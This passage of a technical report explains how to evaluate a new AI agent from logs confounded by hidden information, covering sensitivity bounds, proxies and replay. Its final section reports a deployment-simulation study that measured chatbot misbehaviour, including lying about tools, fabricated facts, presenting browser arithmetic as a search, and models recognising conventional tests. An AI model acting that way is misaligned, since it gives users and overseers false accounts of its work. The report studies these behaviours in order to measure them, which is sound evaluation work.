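| Memory | Reasoned | Yes, with a copy made before the decision | Yes |
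| Routing between models | Reasoned | Yes, if the router sometimes chooses at random | Yes |
| System load | Reasoned; one study checked for it and found no failures | Yes, unless overload fixes the action | Yes, unless overload fixes the action |
| Filtering after the fact | Reasoned | Yes, if every decision stays in the log | No |

**Human approval or takeover.** Editors at Microsoft's news site MSN sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the software's choice. Agarwal and colleagues report that systems typically log only the override, so the recorded probability belongs to a different action from the recorded one. When they simulated this error in 10% of the training records, performance estimated from the training records differed from performance on test records by a factor of 3.0, compared with less than 5% when the records were correct. The simulation covers only this mismatch.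 Real editors may also lock stories they expect people to click on, which would add confounding. The supervisors' takeovers at Alibaba carried the same risk.

The shop can log each action the agent proposed, with the probability that the agent would propose it, and treat the supervisor's response as part of the outcome. The estimate then describes how the candidate would perform under the same supervisors, provided they respond to its proposals as they did to the old agent's. To learn how the candidate would perform unsupervised, the shop has to leave a random share of cases unsupervised.

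A system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation, can be a confounder only if it varies between customers, as when a shop uses a stricter prompt for those with a history of fraud. Retrieved documents vary even more. An agent may look up an account, find that a refund is already on its way, and resolve the case alone, leaving the customer happy.

Looking up the account later may not recover what the agent read. Agarwal and colleagues found that web systems often store a reference to a database entry that other programs keep updating. In their simulation, replacing the browsing history in 20% of training records with default values produced a discrepancy of 1.2 times. The software should save the exact text the agent read, or at least the true propensity.

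Some agents keep notes from earlier conversations. The shop needs a copy of these notes from just before the decision, because the agent may update them after the case, and a later copy could reveal the action or the result. A similar leak caused the largest error that Agarwal and colleagues measured, a discrepancy of 8.7 times, when they included the chosen action among the context features.

Many services send difficult requests to a stronger model and easy ones to a cheaper one. If the log treats both models as one agent, it omits the router's estimate of difficulty. Recording which model was used and the router's probability of choosing it fixes this if the router sometimes chooses at random. If the router follows a fixed rule, the stronger model never handles easy requests, and the service needs to send a random share of requests to the other model.

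**System load.** On a busy afternoon, calls to the model may time out, and the software may hand those cases to people who already have long queues. Handing cases over would then look worse than it is. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar effect in language models playing the party game Werewolf. A failed call could hurt one side more than the other, so the researchers logged the load, failed calls, retries and default actions. They found no failed calls with either 4 or 32 simultaneous requests. The side without werewolves won 39% of 200 games at the lower load and 30% of 100 games at the higher one, a gap that chance could easily produce.

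Deleting records after the outcome is known causes selection bias, which is strictly different from confounding, and saved propensities don't protect against it. Suppose the customers in the 50 hard cases that the old agent resolved alone all complain, and a clean-up moves their records to another system. The inverse-propensity estimate with saved propensities rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, but the self-normalised estimate rises to 1.00. The average weight falls to 0.53, which is a warning sign. The shop should keep at least the action, propensity and reward for every decision.

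Rewards can disappear in a similar way if some arrive later than others. Agarwal and colleagues therefore hold every record for the same period, ten minutes at MSN, before using it.

When the shop can't list everything that influenced its agent, it can decide a share of cases by flipping a fair coin and mark those cases in the log. If it evaluates the candidate on only 100 of them, the estimate will be about 0.50, with a standard error of 0.087. That is typically enough to show that the candidate is worse than the old agent, while 100,000 ordinary records would suggest that it is better.

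### Facebook's advertising experiments

Researchers can measure confounding in real data by running an experiment, hiding its control group, and trying to recover the result from the remaining records. In *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer did this with 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. Each experiment had randomly assigned users to a test group, who could see an advertisement, or a control group, who could not. The platform's auctions decided which users in the test group saw the advertisement, and 77% of them did in the median experiment.

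The researchers compared users who saw the advertisement with test-group users who didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 features. These included age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of how each user would respond. One method, stratified propensity score matching, compared users with similar estimated chances of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, also modelled the outcomes, much as the doubly robust estimator does. The table shows the median lift, the percentage increase in each outcome due to the advertisement.

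| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method gave median lifts about three to five times too high. The median experiment had about 7.3 million users, so small samples don't explain the error. Gordon and colleagues regard it as more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Each auction uses details about the user and the competing advertisements at that moment, which the platform doesn't normally keep. The researchers had to estimate the propensities from the remaining data, so the saved-propensity result gave no protection against confounding.

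The estimates were better when a smaller share of users had seen the advertisement, perhaps because there were more unexposed users to compare them with. Weak overlap may therefore explain part of the error, but better records can also make estimates more accurate. Gordon and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Tunuguntla built a bidding system that kept the details of every bid request. The study's estimate matched the result of a randomised experiment.

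A log can be confounded even when software made the old decisions, as in Facebook's automated auctions. A shop could have the same problem if its agent reads thousands of words before each decision but the shop saves only a summary of them.

### The AI Clinician

Medicine often has no experiment to compare with. Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a system to recommend doses of both every four hours. They built 500 versions from 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions. They used the remaining 20% to compute a 95% lower bound for each version and kept the one with the highest bound.

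Values ran from −100 to 100, with a reward for survival and a penalty for death. The version chosen from the 500 had a lower bound above the 95% upper bound for the doctors. On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the system and 56.9 for the doctors. Testing on this second set of records guards against a lucky choice among the versions, but not against confounding, because doctors in those hospitals also acted on things they saw at the bedside and didn't record.

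Mortality was also lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones. This comparison could mislead in the same way as the one in the kidney-stone example, since doctors may give unusual doses to the patients they are most worried about.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included several of the AI Clinician's developers, explained the danger using similar sepsis records in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so treatment looks harmful if the records understate how sick they were. Policies the group trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Missing support in the data contributed to this, because few of those patients had gone untreated.

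Other omissions can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) mentions patients who move to comfort care, where doctors withdraw treatment because they no longer expect to save them. If the records omit that decision, withdrawing treatment may appear to cause the deaths, so we can't assume that the bias makes a more aggressive policy look worse.

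An analysis can omit a confounder that is in the records. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and trained a policy whose only input was the cluster. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies matched the first on only 26% of treatments. The shop takes a similar risk if it reduces each conversation to a category before estimating propensities.

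Jeter and colleagues (2019) raised a more specific objection. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the weighting favoured healthier patients, and that the AI Clinician's score could have the same fault. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy counts only the patients who received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest. They replied that their system couldn't be benefiting from this bias, because it recommended vasopressors more often than the doctors did. They added that in 513 of the 750 patient states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

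The reply makes it unlikely that the system scored well simply by withholding drugs, but it doesn't show that the score is right. If the recorded states had captured how sick patients were, and some patients in every state had gone untreated, the weights would have corrected for untreated patients being healthier, given a large enough sample. The estimator failed on the no-drug policy, so at least one of these conditions was false or the sample was too small. Any of these faults could also affect the system's score.

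A simulator can reveal such an error because researchers can run the policy in it. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a sepsis simulation by Oberst and Sontag in which estimates from logged data were optimistic about a learned policy that performed poorly when they ran it. The review attributes this to both hidden confounders and limited data.

In their 2019 reply, the AI Clinician's developers called the system "nowhere near ready" to treat patients, and they never presented their lower bound as permission to do so. The follow-up study *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) was registered as an observational study with a planned 64 participants. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study*, doctors at two London hospital trusts say whether a suggested dose looks appropriate, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a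 machine were about to give the dose automatically.

Doctors' answers to the last question could expose a dangerous recommendation and may draw on bedside knowledge missing from the records. But agreement with doctors can't show that the system is better than they are. More recent work has also concentrated on how doctors use the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians chose treatments for patient cases with an AI's help, and the researchers used expert ratings to judge their choices. The study still relies on patient records to estimate how the AI's treatments compare with those of the original doctors.

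## Sensitivity analysis: how much hidden confounding a bound survives

If the shop has lost the old agent's true propensities and never assigned any cases at random, it can't remove the bias from hidden information. It can still use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong that information's influence would have to be to reverse the deployment decision.

### The marginal sensitivity model

The odds of an action are the probability that the agent takes it divided by the probability that it doesn't. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, assumes that hidden information can multiply or divide these odds by at most Γ:

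1/Γ ≤ [ p / (1 − p) ] / [ e / (1 − e) ] ≤ Γ

Here e is the propensity given the recorded context, and p is the probability the old agent actually used. Γ = 1 means hidden information did not influence the action. The model doesn't restrict what the hidden information is or how strongly it affects the outcome.

Importance weighting divides by the propensity, so the shop needs the range of 1/p. Since (1 − p)/p equals 1/p − 1, turning the odds upside down gives

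(1) (1/e − 1) / Γ ≤ 1/p − 1 ≤ Γ · (1/e − 1)

(2) 1 + (1/e − 1) / Γ ≤ 1/p ≤ 1 + Γ · (1/e − 1)

*Data-Driven Influence Functions for Optimization-Based Causal Inference* (2022) describes the resulting analysis as an adversarial version of inverse-propensity weighting. An imagined adversary picks an inverse propensity vᵢ for each record, anywhere in the range on line 2, to make the candidate look as bad as possible:

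worst case = minimum over v of Σᵢ π(Aᵢ | xᵢ) vᵢ Rᵢ / Σᵢ π(Aᵢ | xᵢ) vᵢ

This is the self-normalised version used in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017). The paper shows that it is easy to compute, because the adversary gives the largest values to the records with the lowest rewards and the smallest values to those with the highest.

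In the hidden-severity example, the old agent resolved 500 of 1,000 cases alone and 450 of them ended well. The recorded propensity is 0.5, so each inverse propensity lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. The upper limit is exactly Γ times the lower one. For the candidate that resolves every case alone, the adversary therefore counts each failure Γ times as heavily as each success:

worst case = 450 / (450 + 50Γ) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1Γ)

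At Γ = 3 the bound equals the baseline's value of 0.75. At Γ = 9 it is 0.50, the candidate's true value. The worst case matches the truth here because the old agent resolved easy cases alone with odds of 9 to 1 and hard ones with odds of 1 to 9, and difficulty fully determined how those cases ended.

### A tighter worst case

Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, showed that this bound is lower than it needs to be, because the adversary can pick propensities that contradict the log. At Γ = 3, the adversary gives each success an inverse propensity of 4/3 and each failure 4. The 500 records would then stand for 800 cases (600 successes and 200 failures), but the log has 1,000. If we require the total to be 1,000, the failures can still stand for at most 200 cases, so the successes must stand for the other 800, which raises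 the worst-case success rate from 0.75 to 0.80.

| Γ | Range of true propensities | Simple worst case | Tighter worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.14 to 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For Γ up to 9, the tighter bound is 0.95 − 0.05Γ. Under this bound, cases that would fail if the agent resolved them alone can be at most Γ times as common among the cases it handed over as among those it kept. The agent failed in 10% of the cases it kept, so at Γ = 4 it could fail in up to 40% of the cases it handed over. People also failed in 40% of those cases, so at that rate the candidate and the baseline would be equally good.

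When the log has many recorded contexts, the totals have to match in each one. Dorn and Guo proved that a single constraint, based on a quantile of the outcome in each context, captures all these requirements. The improvement is largest when the context predicts the outcome well. In one of their examples with Γ = 2, if the context explains three quarters of the variation in outcomes, the simple interval is at least twice as wide as the correct one. Errors in the estimated quantiles make the interval too wide, which is the safer error. Their statistical guarantees assume a continuous outcome, so they don't strictly cover the shop's rewards of 0 and 1.

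### The break-even Γ

The break-even Γ is the Γ at which the candidate's worst-case value falls to the baseline's value. Here it is 3 with the simple bound and 4 with the tighter one. A deployment gate can report it next to the lower confidence bound, so readers can judge whether hidden information could plausibly have been that influential.

These figures treat the 90% success rate as exact, but in a finite log it may be too high by chance. The worst case magnifies this error because it would have counted each missing failure Γ times. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by bootstrapping the worst case instead of the estimate. They proved that in large samples the resulting bound holds with at least the stated confidence for every hidden influence within the limit Γ.

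The table gives approximate break-even values for the simple bound after subtracting sampling error at 95% confidence, treating the baseline's 0.75 as exact.

| Records | Break-even Γ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 |

If the shop uses Hoeffding's inequality for the success rate instead of an approximate bound, the break-even value for 1,000 records drops to 1.8. More data raises it towards 3, but never above 3. With 100,000 records, the approval would hold only if hidden information changed the odds by less than a factor of 2.9.

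The range of inverse propensities becomes very wide when the recorded propensity is close to zero. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) extends the bootstrap approach to logs where support or overlap also fails.

### Confounding at every step

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues showed in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that long episodes are much harder. They limit the hidden influence slightly differently from the marginal model, by limiting the ratio between the odds of an action under any two values of the hidden information. In the hidden-severity example those odds are 9 and 1/9, so their Γ is 81, compared with 9 in the marginal model.

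Their illustration has no states, and its actions have no effect. A hidden coin flip decides whether the whole episode ends with a reward of 1 or 0. The old agent can see the coin. With Γ = 2 on their scale, it chooses action 1 in 59% of steps when the reward will be 1 and in 41% when it will be 0. A candidate that always takes action 1 is worth 0.5, like every other policy. But among logged episodes that contain only action 1, the odds of a reward are Γ^(T/2), where T is the number of steps. Even with unlimited data, importance weighting therefore estimates the candidate's value as 0.59 for one step, 0.85 for five and 0.97 for ten. A worst-case bound has to allow for errors this large in either direction, which makes it nearly useless.

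The situation is better if hidden information affected only one decision and the evaluator knows which one. For the shop, that decision might be a supervisor's first choice of where to send a case, if the software follows recorded rules after that. The simplest bound divides every positive weighted reward by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. For the hidden-severity candidate, it gives 0.9/Γ, which falls to 0.75 at Γ = 1.2.

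Namkoong and colleagues derived a much better bound. It keeps the logged outcomes where the old agent already took the candidate's action, and uses a pessimistic prediction only for the remaining cases. To get that prediction, they fit a model that penalises overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. For the shop this gives

V ≥ 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1Γ),

which reaches 0.75 at Γ = 6 and the true value of 0.50 at Γ = 81.

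Both bounds were tested in two medical simulations. In the first, doctors treat sepsis for up to five steps, and unrecorded conditions influence only the initial decision about antibiotics. The test compared giving antibiotics immediately with withholding them, and giving them immediately was better in the simulator. The second simulation concerns children with autism who speak very little. One policy starts with language therapy and adds a speech-generating device after 12 weeks if progress is slow, and the other uses the device from the start. Clinicians' unrecorded impressions influence the decision at 12 weeks.

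| Simulation | True Γ in the log | Break-even, simple bound | Break-even, better bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5 | 1.75 | 5.6 |
| Autism, with confounding | 2 | Not given | 4.2 |
| Autism, without confounding | 1 | 1.32 | 2.78 |

In the sepsis simulation, the better bound supported the right conclusion even when it allowed for slightly more confounding than there was. In another version of the autism simulation, the adaptive policy was worse, but standard evaluation ranked it first. The bound at Γ = 2 correctly showed that confounding alone could explain the policy's apparent advantage. However, the simulations were built so that only one known decision was confounded. The paper also reports that overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps, and that allowing for even two to five confounded decisions would require new methods.

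### Long horizons and persistent traits

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding at every step of an endless episode. They use the marginal model and work with state frequencies, which avoids multiplying weights. Their bounds are the narrowest possible under their assumptions. One assumption is that the confounding is "memoryless", meaning that the ratio between how often the candidate and the old agent visit a state does not depend on the hidden information. They warn that without a restriction of this kind, bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative".

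One of their tests is a two-state random walk in which the old agent appears to choose each action half the time. It actually chooses a given action with probability 1/4 or 3/4, depending on a hidden factor, which corresponds to Γ = 3. The bounds at Γ = 3 contained the true value in every version of the walk they tried.

The assumption holds if the hidden factor, such as a gust of wind, is drawn anew at each step. Kallus and Zhou say that it also holds for a fixed trait of each person, but this seems too broad. Suppose patient customers stay calm with either agent, while impatient ones become annoyed more often with the candidate. The ratio for the state "annoyed" then depends on the hidden trait, so the assumption fails.

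Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, identifies this difference as the reason the two earlier papers reached such different conclusions. He developed bounds for freshly drawn confounders and tested them on four small problems with 4 to 20 steps, in which the candidate was better than the baseline if there was no confounding. His basic bound fell to the baseline's value at Γ = 6 in one problem and at Γ below 3 in the other three. Adding a limit on how much the hidden factor can change what happens next made the bounds considerably tighter.

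Bruns-Smith also compared his method with that of Namkoong and colleagues, which allows persistent traits, on problems where only the first decision was confounded. In one problem, the candidate's value without confounding was 0.52, and his lower bound was 0.25 while theirs was 0.04. In another, the value was −15.7, and his bound was −16.0 while theirs was −64.5. He concludes that persistent confounders need different methods. Conversations probably fall into this harder category, because a customer's patience or honesty lasts from one message to the next.

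Kallus and Zhou recommend using such analyses to guide, rather than replace, further investigation, data collection or a randomised trial.

### Choosing a value of Γ

Someone still has to decide how large Γ might be. One approach is to hide a recorded variable and measure how much the odds of the agent's action change. In the earlier log of 600 routine requests and 400 disputes, the old agent resolved 62% of all cases alone but only 20% of disputes. These odds differ by a factor of about 6.5, which is the Γ that corresponds to leaving out the request type. If the log is missing a variable as informative as request type, a break-even value of 4 is too low.

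*Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) applies this idea to groups of variables, and suggests averaging over random groups when there are too many groups to try them all. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds the comparison into the model by limiting unmeasured confounding to a multiple of measured confounding, because the absolute size of a sensitivity parameter is hard to judge.

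In a simple regression, researchers can compare the effect they are studying directly with the effect of a measured factor. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) uses the example of how a child's death affects siblings' education. The estimated harm was clearly larger than the estimated effect of coming from a Catholic family. The regression omitted whether the child who died was disabled, but a reader who believes this matters less than being Catholic can still conclude that the death did harm.

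These comparisons are only suggestive. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) points out that they limit the real confounder only if it resembles the recorded variables, which is a strong assumption. For the marginal model, *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) notes that the hidden confounder must produce the same worst-case error for an individual as the recorded variable that was left out. An agent that reads a whole conversation may learn much more from it than the few fields in the log contain.

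A negative control is an outcome that the action can't have affected. For the shop, this could be whether the customer had complained in the week before writing in. If the old agent handed over more of the customers who had complained, among cases with the same recorded context, it probably had information that the log lacks. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) gives a medical example, infection within ten days of a vaccination. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) explains that an association with a negative control suggests hidden confounding. Finding no association is weaker evidence against it, because a confounder may affect the real outcome without affecting the control. A negative control doesn't give a value of Γ by itself.

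A small randomised sample can put a lower bound on the strength of hidden confounding. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) uses randomised trials to test whether the confounding in other data exceeds a given strength, and derives a lower bound from that test. Suppose the shop flips a coin in 100 cases, the agent resolves 50 of them alone, and 25 of those end well. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.62. The tighter worst case doesn't fall that low until Γ = 6.7, so the hidden influence must be at least about that strong. Since this is above the break-even value of 4, the gate should refuse the candidate.

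The sample can show that a value of Γ is too small, but not that it is large enough. Γ limits the hidden influence in each case, and biases in different kinds of cases may cancel in the average.

### The objection that Γ is arbitrary

One weakness of the marginal model, according to *A simple sensitivity analysis method for unmeasured confounders via linear programming* (2023), is that a plausible range is hard to define. A team that wants to deploy can argue for a small Γ, while its critics can argue for a large one. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) reports that researchers even disagree about whether the parameter needs a practical meaning. Some think it is enough to allow that the original assumption may be false. Others, including the economist James Heckman, want parameters that people can interpret.

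The interpretable version seems more useful for a deployment gate, because someone has to defend the number. The best reply to the objection is an example from the 1950s, when the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 that, for that to explain the difference, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. They didn't need to know the true figure, because few people found a factor of nine believable.

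Ignoring hidden confounding means assuming that Γ = 1. Zhao and colleagues describe a 1990 review which concluded that observational data strongly supported the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene (95% interval 3% to 36%).

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids Γ by deriving a lower bound that uses only the range of possible rewards. For the shop, similar reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.45, if we assume that the candidate would fail in all 500 cases that the old agent handed over. A gate that used this bound would rarely approve a candidate that differed much from the old agent.

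Steier suggests trusting the estimate when the range of possible values is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. A narrow range is reassuring only if Γ was large enough, so before anyone calculates the break-even value, the shop should agree on the Γ that a candidate must survive.

### Estimating the value despite the confounder

Other methods estimate the candidate's value as a single number instead of a range. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists proxies and instruments among them. Each replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with another that usually can't be verified from the log.

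**Proxy variables** are recorded signs of the hidden factor. Suppose 80% of hard cases begin with a long message, against 20% of easy ones, and 70% of hard cases come from customers who have written before, against 30% of easy ones. If the shop simply adds both facts to the context and reweights as usual, the estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.80. This is still above the baseline, because the two signs reveal difficulty only imperfectly. But the shop can use one sign to learn how the other relates to success:

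| Cases resolved alone | Long messages | Ended well |
|---|---|---|
| Customer had written before | 32.4% | 79.4% |
| New customer | 22.7% | 95.5% |

The success rate falls by about 1.67 points for each percentage point increase in the share of long messages. Long messages make up 26% of the cases resolved alone but 50% of all cases. A candidate that resolves everything alone would therefore lose about 24 × 1.67 = 40 points, which reduces 0.90 to the true value of 0.50.

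This works only if difficulty alone links the two signs to each other, to the old agent's choice and to the outcome. The share of long messages must also differ clearly between returning and new customers. If the shares were equal, the calculation would divide by zero, and if they were close, small chance errors in them would cause very large errors in the result.

For longer episodes, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses the previous and current observations as the two proxies. The hidden factor must persist, since an earlier observation contains no information about a factor drawn afresh at each step. Certain matrices that link observations to hidden states must also be invertible, which is like the requirement not to divide by zero in the shop example. In a simulated clinic with an unrecorded risk profile, the method earned about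 1.4% more than one that ignored the confounding. But that clinic has eight combinations of health and risk and only four possible observations, so one of the required matrices isn't square and can't be inverted. The small gain is therefore weak evidence for the exact theorem.

An **instrument** is a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the action. If the shop had randomly assigned customers to a strict or a lenient threshold for handing cases over to staff, the assignment would be an instrument. The length of the staff queue would not be one, because a long queue also delays the cases handed to staff. With an instrument, the shop can estimate the effect only for cases whose handling the instrument changes. To evaluate a candidate that resolves every case alone, the shop must also make an assumption about the other cases, such as that the effect is the same for them.

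Finding a valid instrument is often the hardest part. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) develops a test that identifies valid instruments under certain assumptions, then uses those instruments to learn a policy from demonstrations. The method may perform worse when the pattern of confounding changes over time.

**Data from several environments** can help when no single log is enough. One branch of the shop might record signs of difficulty that another omits. Liao and colleagues combine such sources with instruments, proxies and negative controls to estimate rewards in the environment where the policy will run. They cite two related methods from 2025, one for instruments recorded only in an auxiliary population and one for proxies collected across several domains. For simple linear models, the loss from using their learned policy instead of the best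 one shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of records.

The evaluator has to know which parts of the process are the same everywhere. The shop might assume, for instance, that hard cases respond to the agent in the same way at both branches. Liao and colleagues choose policies by lower bounds, but even those bounds can be too high if the shop wrongly assumes that the branches are alike in some respect.

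## Regenerating responses from logged contexts

If the candidate is a language model, the shop can avoid importance weights altogether. It can take a logged conversation, remove the old agent's reply and have the candidate write its own. A grader, which can be a person or another model, then scores the new reply. This method is called replay, and its estimate is a plain average over n logged contexts:

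V̂_replay = (1/n) Σᵢ ĝ(xᵢ, yᵢ), where the candidate writes each reply yᵢ

Here ĝ is the grader's score. The estimate doesn't use the old agent's probability of writing yᵢ, so replay needs neither propensities nor support for the next reply. It also avoids the variance that importance weights add. With 1,000 contexts and scores from 0 to 1, the margin in Hoeffding's bound is 0.039 regardless of reply length, compared with 0.155 for the disputes candidate, whose weights went up to 4. In Landesberg and Narayan's study, scoring fresh responses ranked 94% of pairs of policies correctly.

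### What replay assumes instead

Replay can't reuse the logged rewards, because those are the results of the old agent's replies. The grader can detect some failures from the new reply alone, such as a claim to have checked an account that the agent never opened. But the shop's reward depends on whether the customer writes again within seven days, and no customer has received the new reply. So the grader has to predict the outcome, which makes replay a version of the direct method.

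If the shop fits the grader to logged outcomes, it faces the problems of support and confounding again. In the hidden-severity example, the grader would predict that 90% of cases resolved alone end well. Replay would then estimate the value of the candidate that resolves every case alone at 0.90, although its true value is 0.50.

The log must also contain everything the candidate would read in live use, because the candidate needs that text to write a reply. Saving the old agent's true propensity does not remove this requirement.

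Replay can also mislead on later contexts, because the old agent helped to create them. In the earlier example, 20% of the old agent's customers were annoyed at the tenth dispute, but 40% of the candidate's would be. If the candidate succeeds with 70% of calm customers and 40% of annoyed ones, replay estimates its success rate on that dispute as 0.64, while the true rate is 0.58. The opening message of a conversation doesn't have this problem, since it arrives before either agent has acted.

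| Premise | Importance weighting | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the next action | Needed | Not needed |
| Known propensities | Needed | Not needed |
| No unmeasured confounder | Needed, unless the log has the true propensities | Needed if the grader learns from logged outcomes |
| Accurate grader | Not needed, because the log has real rewards | Needed |
| Realistic tools | Not needed | Needed if the agent uses tools |
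| Contexts like those the candidate would create | Not needed, because the weights correct for the difference | Needed after the first reply |

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested replay on ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI by forecasting how often a new model would misbehave. This rate is also an average, where each response scores 1 if it misbehaves and 0 otherwise.

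They drew user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, kept everything up to each message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated audit searched the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then graded each response for known kinds. After the release, the same graders scored real conversations with the new model, which showed how accurate the forecasts were.

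The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed it. They left out business customers, software developers' traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as lying about its tools. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

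### How good the forecasts were

The main comparison was with Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, so three releases gave 27 predictions of a rise or fall.

| Actual change in the rate | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

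The simulation was much better at predicting large changes, but the sample is small. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model gave any unsafe response to the test prompts, so the method could not predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 large changes right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two.

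Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

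Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the result as a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a much smaller median error, a factor of 1.5, over all the releases. It also notes that occasional large errors make any single forecast harder to trust, because a predicted rise may come from the simulation rather than the model.

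The simplest rival forecast is that each rate will stay the same. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues measured how surprising each forecast p made the actual count of K cases in N responses:

score = −[ K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p) ] / N

The simulation had the better (lower) score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average, so it did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). Common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools roughly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining gap. The simulation had been slightly ahead until the researchers corrected the previous rate of fabricated facts, which they had miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7.

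The simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in the first group. A team preparing a release also doesn't know which group a behaviour will fall into.

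Replay has an advantage over artificial tests, which a model may recognise and treat differently from real use. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records in each group of conventional evaluations.

### Context shift and environment fidelity

After the release, the researchers could also replay GPT-5.4 on contexts from its own conversations, which let them split each error into two factors. Let r_old be the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 answers contexts from GPT-5.2's conversations, and r_own the rate when it answers contexts from its own. Then

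forecast / actual = r_old / actual = ( r_old / r_own ) · ( r_own / actual )

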